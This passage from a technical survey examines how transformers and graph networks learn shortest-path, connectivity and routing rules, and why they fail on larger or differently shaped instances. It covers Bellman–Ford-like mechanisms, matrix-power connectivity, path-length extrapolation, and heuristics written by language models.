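The network's first layer produces edge embeddings similar to the spectral embedding. Cohen and colleagues compared the distances between edges in the two embeddings. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.91 and 0.93 for networks with one, two or four attention heads and 0.83 for networks with eight. In the second layer, one head attends mainly to the edges at the current node and another to the edges at the target.

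From these findings they derived Spectral Line Navigation (SLN), an algorithm that needs no neural network. At each step, SLN compares the edges at the current node with the edges at the target, finds the pair closest together in the spectral embedding, and follows that pair's edge from the current node. To get from node 1 to node 3 of the ring, it compares edges 1–2 and 6–1 with edges 2–3 and 3–4. On a circle of radius 1, the closest pair is 1–2 and 2–3, at distance 1, while 6–1 is at least 1.73 from both target edges. SLN therefore moves to node 2, then takes edge 2–3 to the target.

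SLN found a shortest path in 99.32% of the test cases. This figure may be optimistic, because about 20% of the graphs needed more than one eigenvector, and a user who doesn't know the shortest path has no obvious way to choose how many to use. Similar accuracy also doesn't prove that the network runs SLN, since two different methods can both be right 99% of the time.

A test of network size gives stronger evidence. A graph with 10 nodes has up to 45 edges, so the Laplacian of its line graph has up to 45 rows. Cohen and colleagues predicted that embeddings with fewer than 45 dimensions would be too small. Networks with 64 or more dimensions learned the task, and a network with 32 failed. The 32-dimension network learned the task when the graphs had at most 25 edges, but not when they had up to 35.

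The learned rule thus differs from Bellman–Ford and is probably an approximation based on distances. The network's errors fit this reading, because they occur mostly where many other paths are only slightly longer than the shortest. The network's vocabulary has only ten node labels, so it cannot take larger graphs as input, and how the rule would perform on them is unknown.

### Connectivity by matrix powers

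Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found an exact rule with a limited range. Their networks receive a graph's adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and for every node paired with itself. They output whether a path connects each pair of nodes.

We can answer this question by multiplying A by itself. Entry (i, j) of Aᵏ counts the k-step walks from i to j, where a step may also stay in place, so it is positive exactly when j is at most k edges from i.

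An attention layer in their simplified transformer computes

(1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) h,

where n is the number of nodes, h holds a row of features for each node and W is the learned weight matrix. If h is A and W is the identity matrix, the result is proportional to A · A · A, or A³. The product of h and hᵀ gives nodes i and k a positive score if they have a neighbour in common, which puts them at most two edges apart. Node i then adds up the neighbour lists of all such nodes k, and these extend one edge further. A second layer does the same with A³ and produces A⁹. Each layer triples the reach, so L layers cover 3ᴸ edges. In a chain of ten nodes, the first node's reach extends to the fourth node after one layer and to the tenth after two. Bellman–Ford needs nine rounds to get that far.

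Ye and colleagues proved that this limit is tight for networks with non-negative weights. Any such network with L layers makes a mistake on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1, where the diameter is the greatest distance between two connected nodes. Experiments without the restriction on weights gave the same limit: two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart but unreliable beyond that, and three-layer networks were reliable up to 27 edges.

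### When training produces a shortcut

A network that can represent the algorithm doesn't necessarily learn it. Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on a billion random graphs with 20 nodes, in which each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of sharing an edge. On new random graphs, the network almost always got every pair of nodes right. But it completely solved almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every pair shares an edge). Two layers are enough to cover the greatest distance in these chains, which is 9.

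The weights of the simplified transformer explain the failure. They converge to a sum of two parts:

W = (A′ ⊗ I) + (B′ ⊗ J),

where I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and A′ and B′ are small learned matrices. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of the small matrix multiplies a full copy of the large one. The I part computes the matrix powers. The J part ignores which nodes are neighbours and scores each pair by the product of the two nodes' degrees, the number of edges each has. In a random graph this is a decent guess, because two nodes with many edges usually both belong to the largest connected piece. In the two cliques, however, every node has the same degree, so a pair in different cliques gets the same score as a pair in one clique.

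The training graphs determine which part grows. If two connected nodes are 12 edges apart, the I part of a two-layer network gives the pair a score of zero whatever its weights, so only a larger J part can reduce the error. Disconnected graphs push the J part down, because it also gives positive scores to pairs with no path between them. If the training data contain many connected graphs with diameters above 9, the J part remains after training.

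The remedy is to leave those graphs out of training. When Ye and colleagues trained the same standard transformer only on graphs with diameters up to 9, it generalised to the two chains and did better on the two cliques. In a one-layer network, whose limit is a diameter of 3, training only on graphs within that limit raised the I part's share of the weights to nearly 100%. Including a few graphs beyond the limit does little harm. The one-layer network still solved the chains perfectly as long as the I part made up more than roughly 90% of the weights, measured by their squares.

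Restricting the training graphs too much also hurts. When the one-layer network was trained only on graphs with diameters of at most 2, it solved chains up to that length but failed at 3, even though a single layer can cover 3 edges. When it was trained on graphs with diameters up to 4, it relied partly on node degrees. A maximum diameter of 3 worked best.

The remedy produces the exact algorithm only for paths within the network's range. A connected graph with 20 nodes can have a diameter of 19, and a two-layer network cannot reliably recognise paths that long, whatever its training data.

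In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers trained on grids reached near-perfect accuracy, while those trained on disconnected chains struggled to generalise. The paper suggests this is because a grid fits into a low-dimensional space, where connectivity is easy to infer, and separate chains do not.

### Paths longer than those in training

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the best-designed test of path length in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, because it tests longer paths separately from unfamiliar maps. They built grid maps with some connections blocked and trained an eight-layer transformer in two stages. It first learned the layout of all the maps from ten million random walks, after which it produced valid paths but never shortest ones. They then trained it on shortest paths of up to 20 steps on one map with 2,000 nodes. The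 network receives only the start and end, and has to output the moves (north, south, east or west) without intermediate reasoning.

The network found a shortest path more than 90% of the time on maps for which it had seen no shortest paths, when the path had at most 20 steps. Its success rate dropped on longer paths, by almost the same amount on the training map as on the other maps.

A longer path has more chances for error, so some decline in accuracy is unavoidable. To measure this effect, Tong and colleagues split each long path into two halves short enough to fall within the training range and posed each half as a separate question.

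| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One half correct | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both halves correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole path correct, given that both halves are | 81.1% | 58.9% |

If errors on the two halves of each path were the only problem, the network would solve about 80% of the paths of 31 to 40 steps, but it solved 53%. Tong and colleagues attribute the difference to instability when the network applies its rule many times in a row. The comparison slightly overstates this instability, because the network is given the midpoint when the halves are asked as separate questions and otherwise has to find it. Even so, a network that had learned an exact shortest-path rule would not lose so much accuracy from ten or twenty extra steps.

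The network may be following a rule like the one Cohen and colleagues found. A small auxiliary network could predict from its internal vectors which of ten ranges the remaining distance to the target fell in, with up to 86% accuracy. Tong and colleagues suggest that the network moves to whichever neighbour is closer to the target. They tested these predictions only up to 20 steps, so their results do not show whether the distance estimate breaks down on longer paths.

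They also tried several remedies:

- Adding a few paths of 32 or 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step paths to nearly 90%. Adding paths of 22 or 24 steps helped little even at 12% of the data, and paths of 80 steps made the results worse.
- Reinforcement learning prevented the overfitting that came with long supervised training, but never beat the best supervised network.
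- Drawing ten paths and keeping the shortest improved success at every length, but the decline with length remained.

The first result means that a user can extend the range cheaply, but only by supplying solved paths of about the length required.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), a six-layer transformer learned something closer to an exact algorithm but still failed soon beyond its training range. It had to choose the next node on the way to a goal in directed graphs of up to 41 nodes. Each layer combines the sets of nodes reachable from different nodes, which can double the reach per layer. Trained on problems that required a lookahead of up to 12 steps, the network also solved those that required 13 or 14, but none beyond. Six layers of doubling could in principle reach 64 steps, but the network often combined smaller sets than it could have, since nothing in training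 required more. The one-layer network of Ye and colleagues had the same weakness when trained only on graphs of diameter up to 2.

Some researchers reuse the same layers as often as an instance requires, much as Bellman–Ford repeats its update. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares this design with an ordinary transformer on whether one node can be reached from another, after training on paths of one to five steps. The ordinary transformer was 77% accurate at six steps and no better than guessing from eight, while the network with repeated layers solved paths of up to eight steps. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that extra repetitions may help only up to a point, which depends on how the network was trained.

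### Large language models

Large language models have far more layers and can write out intermediate steps, but they still have trouble with long chains of connections. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested eight models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families on long texts listing citations among scientific papers. Each model had to decide whether a chain of citations linked two given papers. When the chain had 16 or more papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost every question, so their accuracy was no better than guessing.

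Habitually answering "no" is also a shortcut. In a multiple-choice version with one reachable paper among the options, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two GPT-5.6 models tested, was 68% accurate. When Tran and Saparov added the option that none of the papers was reachable, which was never correct, the model chose it in 85 of 100 cases and its accuracy fell to 14%. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%, so not all language models have this weakness. The test is also weak evidence about extrapolation, because the lengths of the paths in these models' training data are unknown.

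### How far the small experiments carry

The detailed explanations come from very small graphs, with at most 10 nodes in Cohen and colleagues' work and 8 to 64 in Ye and colleagues'. Ye and colleagues' proofs assume non-negative weights and an attention layer without the usual softmax. Their experiments with a standard transformer support the limit of 9 edges and the benefit of restricted data, but only for two-layer models with one attention head per layer.

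Tong and colleagues found that many different questions with one solution each make better training data than fewer questions with several solutions each. This also held when they tested a larger language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which has seven billion parameters, on mathematical word problems. They did not repeat the path-length test on that model.

Ye and colleagues could remove the harmful training graphs because they knew an exact algorithm and how much of it each layer could carry out. Routing differs more fundamentally because the TSP is NP-hard and a transformer builds a tour in polynomial time, so the best rule it can learn for all sizes is almost certainly an approximation. Nobody knows at what size a given network's approximation should start to fail.

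## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares nine failures. The routing figures are optimality gaps, and the last column gives the result on the changed test after the repair.

| Case | Constant in training | Changed in the test | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model, TSP | 100 uniform cities | 1,000 cities | 4.4% → 34.8% | Training near the test size, where feasible |
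| POMO, TSP | 100 uniform cities | 1,000 cities | 0.13% → 40.6% | Recomputing embeddings at every step (LEHD): 3.2% |
| LEHD, TSP | 100 uniform cities | 10,000 cities | 0.6% → 27.2% | Choosing among nearby cities on a rescaled map (L2R): 4.8% |
| DIFUSCO with tree search, TSP | 500 uniform cities | 10,000 cities | 5.3%, against 3.8% with no network | Training at 10,000 cities: 2.4% |
| LEHD-style network, CVRP | Vehicle capacity 50 | Capacity 10 | 3.7% → 45.6% | Training on capacities from 10 to 500: 1.9% |
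| POMO, CVRP | Uniform layout | Customers on two thin lines | −0.9% → 50.6% | Mixed normalisation (MixRoute): 1.6% |
| LEHD, TSP | Uniform layout | Library instances instead of uniform ones | 3.1% → 20.1% | Rescaled neighbourhoods (L2R): 9.2% |
| Graph network, shortest paths | Two steps of Bellman–Ford | Six steps, 1,000 nodes | Error 1.8% → 9.5% | Penalty on parameters: 0.4% |
| Two-layer transformer, connectivity | Random graphs, where well-connected nodes usually belong together | Two separate chains | Nearly all graphs right → almost none | No training graphs of diameter above 9: chains solved |

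In each row, something stayed constant during training, so rules that relied on it scored as well as rules that did not. In an invented example with vehicle capacity 50 and mean demand 5, "return to the depot when the van is full" and "return after about ten customers" produce nearly the same routes, so their tour lengths hardly differ. At capacity 500, the second rule uses about ten vans when one or two would do.

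The shortest-path and connectivity rows differ from the others because an exact rule exists for these problems. Some setting of the weights gives the correct answer on every graph within the network's range, and training can find it with the right data or a suitable penalty. Routing has no known fast exact rule, so routing solvers can only transfer better or worse. A method can also transfer well and still produce poor tours. Nearest neighbour transfers almost perfectly, but its optimality gap is about 25% at every size.

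### Local patterns and graph size

Theory can explain why a graph network that fits small graphs perfectly may still fail on larger ones. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) describes each node by its d-pattern, which is everything a graph network with d layers can distinguish about it. If the nodes carry no features, the 1-pattern is the node's number of neighbours, and the 2-pattern adds the neighbour counts of those neighbours. A d-layer network always gives nodes with the same d-pattern the same output, but a network with d + 2 layers can assign any output to each pattern in a finite list.

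This freedom allows a network to be right on all small graphs and wrong on all large ones. Suppose a d-layer network can solve a task at every size, and every large test graph contains at least one node whose d-pattern never occurs in training. Then some network with at most d + 3 layers makes no error on the training graphs and an arbitrarily large error on every test graph. When the task is to make a prediction for each node, the possible error depends on how common the unfamiliar patterns are. If a set of patterns covers 1% of the nodes in small graphs and 60% in large ones, a network can be wrong about 1% of the nodes in training and 60% in the test.

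The theorems show that such networks exist, but not that training finds them. For the simple task of counting a graph's edges, though, Yehudai and colleagues prove that a one-layer network trained on too uniform a dataset learns a rule that fails on graphs of other sizes, with probability 1 over its random starting weights.

Suppose a network learns to count a graph's edges by computing a × (number of nodes) + b × (sum of all neighbour counts). The neighbour counts add up to twice the number of edges, so a = 0 and b = 0.5 is right for every graph. If all training graphs have 10 nodes and 4 edges, a = 0.4 and b = 0 fits them equally well, but it gives 40 for a graph with 100 nodes and 200 edges. A penalty on large weights favours this wrong solution, because 0.4 is smaller than 0.5. Adding one training graph with 10 nodes and 6 edges rules it out. Nerem and colleagues similarly chose their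 training paths for Bellman–Ford to rule out wrong solutions, and their penalty helps because the correct rule there happens to need the fewest parameters.

To find out what ordinary training does, Yehudai and colleagues labelled random graphs with the output of a fixed random network, which guaranteed that a correct solution existed. They trained another network on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes with an edge probability of 0.3, so each node had about 13 neighbours. The loss was effectively zero at the training size but grew as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes, where each node had about 45 neighbours. The network transferred much better when they lowered the edge probability to keep the number of neighbours constant. On graphs of 100 nodes, the loss was lowest at a probability of 0.15, which gives about 15 neighbours. The number of neighbours therefore mattered much more than the number of nodes.

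This fits several of the routing results. A network that connects every city to all others gives each city 99 neighbours in training and 999 on a 1,000-city map. INViT and L2R consider a constant number of cities at a time and rescale them, so the neighbourhoods resemble those in training. But the theorems assume node features from a finite list and edges without lengths, so they don't formally cover maps with continuous coordinates. A constant neighbour count also doesn't explain every result. Joshi and colleagues got better transfer when they connected each city to a fixed share of the others rather than a fixed number, even though a fixed share gives each city more neighbours on larger maps. A network also has to pass information between distant parts of the map.

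### Solved training instances for NP-hard problems

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved a limit on the training data. Their theorem covers yes-or-no problems, such as whether a map has a tour shorter than some length L. A short tour is a proof of "yes" that anyone can check quickly. No one knows a comparable kind of proof of "no" that works for all maps, and complexity theorists generally believe that none exists (the assumption NP ≠ coNP).

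Assuming that some "no" instances have no short proof, a fast program cannot generate every instance with its correct label. The random numbers the program used to generate a map marked "no" would prove that label, because anyone could rerun the program with them and get the same result. If the program could generate every "no" instance, each one would therefore have a short proof. By the same argument, the instances a fast program does generate form an easier problem than the original one.

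Yehuda and colleagues demonstrate the practical danger on the problem of deciding whether the results of one database query always lie within the results of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a slow exact solver and made 99 variants of each pair by rewrites that preserve the answer. A neural network reached 94.2% accuracy on new pairs made in the same way. Its accuracy fell on two sets that the solver had labelled directly, one of which contained all 537 million pairs of a certain small size, so the test set from the same generator had hidden a weakness.

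The theorem does not explain the routing failures in the table. Yehuda and colleagues exclude methods that need no labels, such as the reinforcement learning behind the attention model and POMO. LEHD needs labels, but they come from Concorde, whose running time has no polynomial bound. The theorem also leaves open whether a network can learn to produce tours a few percent above the optimum.

The routing networks have a more ordinary problem, which is that some layouts are too rare to appear in their training data. Uniform random placement can in principle produce any layout, but the chance that all 100 cities fall in the left half of the square is about 10⁻³⁰, and the attention model trained on about 10⁸ maps. Researchers could choose a different training distribution.

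### Heuristics written as code by a language model

A learned heuristic can also be a program instead of a neural network. In automatic heuristic design, a language model writes a short program, such as a formula that rates each candidate for the next city. An evaluator runs the program on training instances and scores it, and the language model uses the scores to write better programs.

*Revisiting Learning to Delegate* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the best-known systems differ. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, gives the language model the source code of earlier programs. EoH (evolution of heuristics) develops a written description of each idea along with its code. ReEvo has the language model compare pairs of programs, explain why one did better and apply the lessons in later rounds. The final program is ordinary code that people can read and edit, and it runs without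 further calls to the language model.

Wang and colleagues tested whether such code transfers better than a network. They started from Learning to Delegate, a 2021 method that repeatedly picks a group of neighbouring routes, re-solves them with a conventional solver and keeps the result if it is shorter. In the original, a fixed rule forms the groups and a trained network ranks them. Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write programs that do both jobs. The model made 157 proposals, for about $110 in charges, and they scored each one on instances with 500 customers. They then chose the best program using separate instances of the same kind and froze its code.

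They tested the program on instances with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 customers whose layouts, depot positions, demands and capacities varied much more. The table shows what share of the starting plan's length each method saved in the same time, with LKH-3 reworking the routes.

| Test instances | Written by the language model | Network trained on uniform layouts | Network trained on clustered and mixed layouts | Hand-written rule |
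|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 customers, familiar kind | 5.20% | 5.35% | 5.37% | 5.27% |
| 500, varied | 7.51% | 7.27% | 7.00% | 7.55% |
| 1,000, varied | 4.10% | 3.73% | 3.50% | 4.06% |
| 2,000, varied | 2.71% | 2.22% | 2.09% | 2.70% |

The code generalized better than the two networks. It was slightly worse than both on familiar instances but better than both on all the varied ones. Its lead over the uniformly trained network grew from 0.24 percentage points at 500 customers to 0.49 at 2,000. The lead at 500 customers cannot come from size, so better size transfer explains only part of the advantage.

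However, the difference between the program and the hand-written rule was never clearly distinguishable from zero on the varied instances. The hand-written rule groups routes whose centres are close together and gives priority to those it has reworked least often. A simple rule based on closeness and counts seems enough for good transfer here, whoever writes it. The choice of rule also mattered less when a different solver, HGS, reworked the routes. The program's lead over the uniformly trained network at 2,000 customers then shrank to 0.08 points, which is within the margin of error.

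Scores on familiar instances poorly predicted which program would transfer best. The programs that ranked second and third in the selection round both did better than the chosen one on every test set. *ES-AHD* (2026) reports a similar reversal for rules evolved on 50-city tours. Its own rules do better up to 100 cities, but ReEvo's are slightly better at the largest size.

Code compares much worse with networks when it has to build the whole solution. In *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) evolved rules on 50-node instances. They used LEHD as a teacher by showing the language model where a program's choices differed from LEHD's. The gaps below are relative to LKH and are calculated from the mean lengths they report.

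| Test instances | Rules evolved with LEHD as teacher | EoH | ReEvo | LEHD itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cities | 13.8% | 14.6% | 15.6% | 0.5% |
| 200 cities | 16.8% | 18.8% | 21.0% | 0.9% |
| TSPLIB | 20.2% | 22.4% | 23.5% | 7.3% |
| 50 customers | 23.3% | 26.0% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| 200 customers | 24.0% | 25.8% | 30.4% | 2.4% |
| Library CVRP instances | 14.5% | 16.4% | 19.4% | 17.5% |

The code performs much worse than LEHD on every test except the library CVRP instances, where the two better sets of rules outperform LEHD. Vehicle capacities in those instances differ from the single value LEHD was trained on. The library figures compare mean lengths, so instances with large coordinates affect them most.

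Other results confirm that readable rules can also lose quality with size. *SimpleEvol* (2026) tests a related system, MCTS-AHD, with five language models, and the gap of MCTS-AHD's rules grew with size for all five. With GPT-4o-mini, the gap was 9.8% at 50 cities, 12.5% at 100 and 14.9% at 200. Code can fail erratically as well. On one CVRPLIB instance with 218 customers, *G-LNS* (2026) reports a gap of 1.8% for EoH's rule and 48.9% for ReEvo's.

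A program whose constants were chosen because they worked well on 50 cities can be as specialised as a trained network. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that how well generated heuristics transfer still depends on the scoring function and the problem interface. But an engineer can read the code and find the constant responsible for poor transfer, which is much harder with a network's weights.

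### Narrow data, architecture or search

Ba and colleagues blame narrow training data for the poor results on library instances. The best evidence is that changing only the data can nearly remove a failure, as it did for vehicle capacity and for the transformer on two chains. Ye and colleagues had first searched extensively over training settings and added more layers, but every version of the transformer still failed.

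More variety does not always help, though. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the network trained on clustered and mixed layouts did worse on all the varied instances than the one trained on uniform layouts, with either repair solver. The clustered and mixed training data did not include uniform layouts, so the experiment compares two narrow datasets rather than a narrow one and a wide one.

The evidence that architecture affects performance off the training distribution comes from experiments that keep the kind of training data constant. Luo, Luo and colleagues trained networks only on uniform maps of 100 cities and tested them on TSPLIB instances with fewer than 5,000 cities. Their 6-layer network of width 128 had a gap of 5.2%, close to LEHD's 5.3%, while their 42-layer network of width 512 had a gap of 1.3%. On the instances with more than 500 cities, the gap fell from 7.2% to 1.9%.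 A deeper and wider network thus removes much of the gap that seems to come from narrow training data.

Part of this improvement may come from more data rather than more varied data. When Luo, Luo and colleagues trained the 6-layer network on 100,000 solved maps, shown 60 times each, its gap at 1,000 cities was 5.7%. With 60 million maps, shown once each, the gap was 2.2%. The larger dataset was just as uniform, but the network also trained for about ten times as many steps.

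Which repair works seems to depend on whether the changed feature affects the correct answer. Map scale doesn't affect the best tour, so a designer can safely remove it by rescaling the input. Vehicle capacity changes the best plan, so the network needs it as an input and has to be trained on several values. This would explain why changing the network helped most with problem size, while training on more varied data helped most with capacity. Built-in knowledge can also limit a solver. Ba and colleagues point out that adding distances to a network's scores only suits problems whose objective is distance.

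Search explains why some solvers seem to transfer well when their networks do not. GFACS, the ant-colony solver, did well on the library instances only with local search, and tree search came close to the optimum at 1,000 cities without a network. But search cannot explain the deep networks' TSPLIB results, because Luo, Luo and colleagues obtained them with greedy decoding.

Luo, Luo and colleagues did not train their deep networks on varied layouts. An experiment that crossed network depth with the variety of the training data, with greedy decoding throughout, would show how much of the remaining gap each accounts for.
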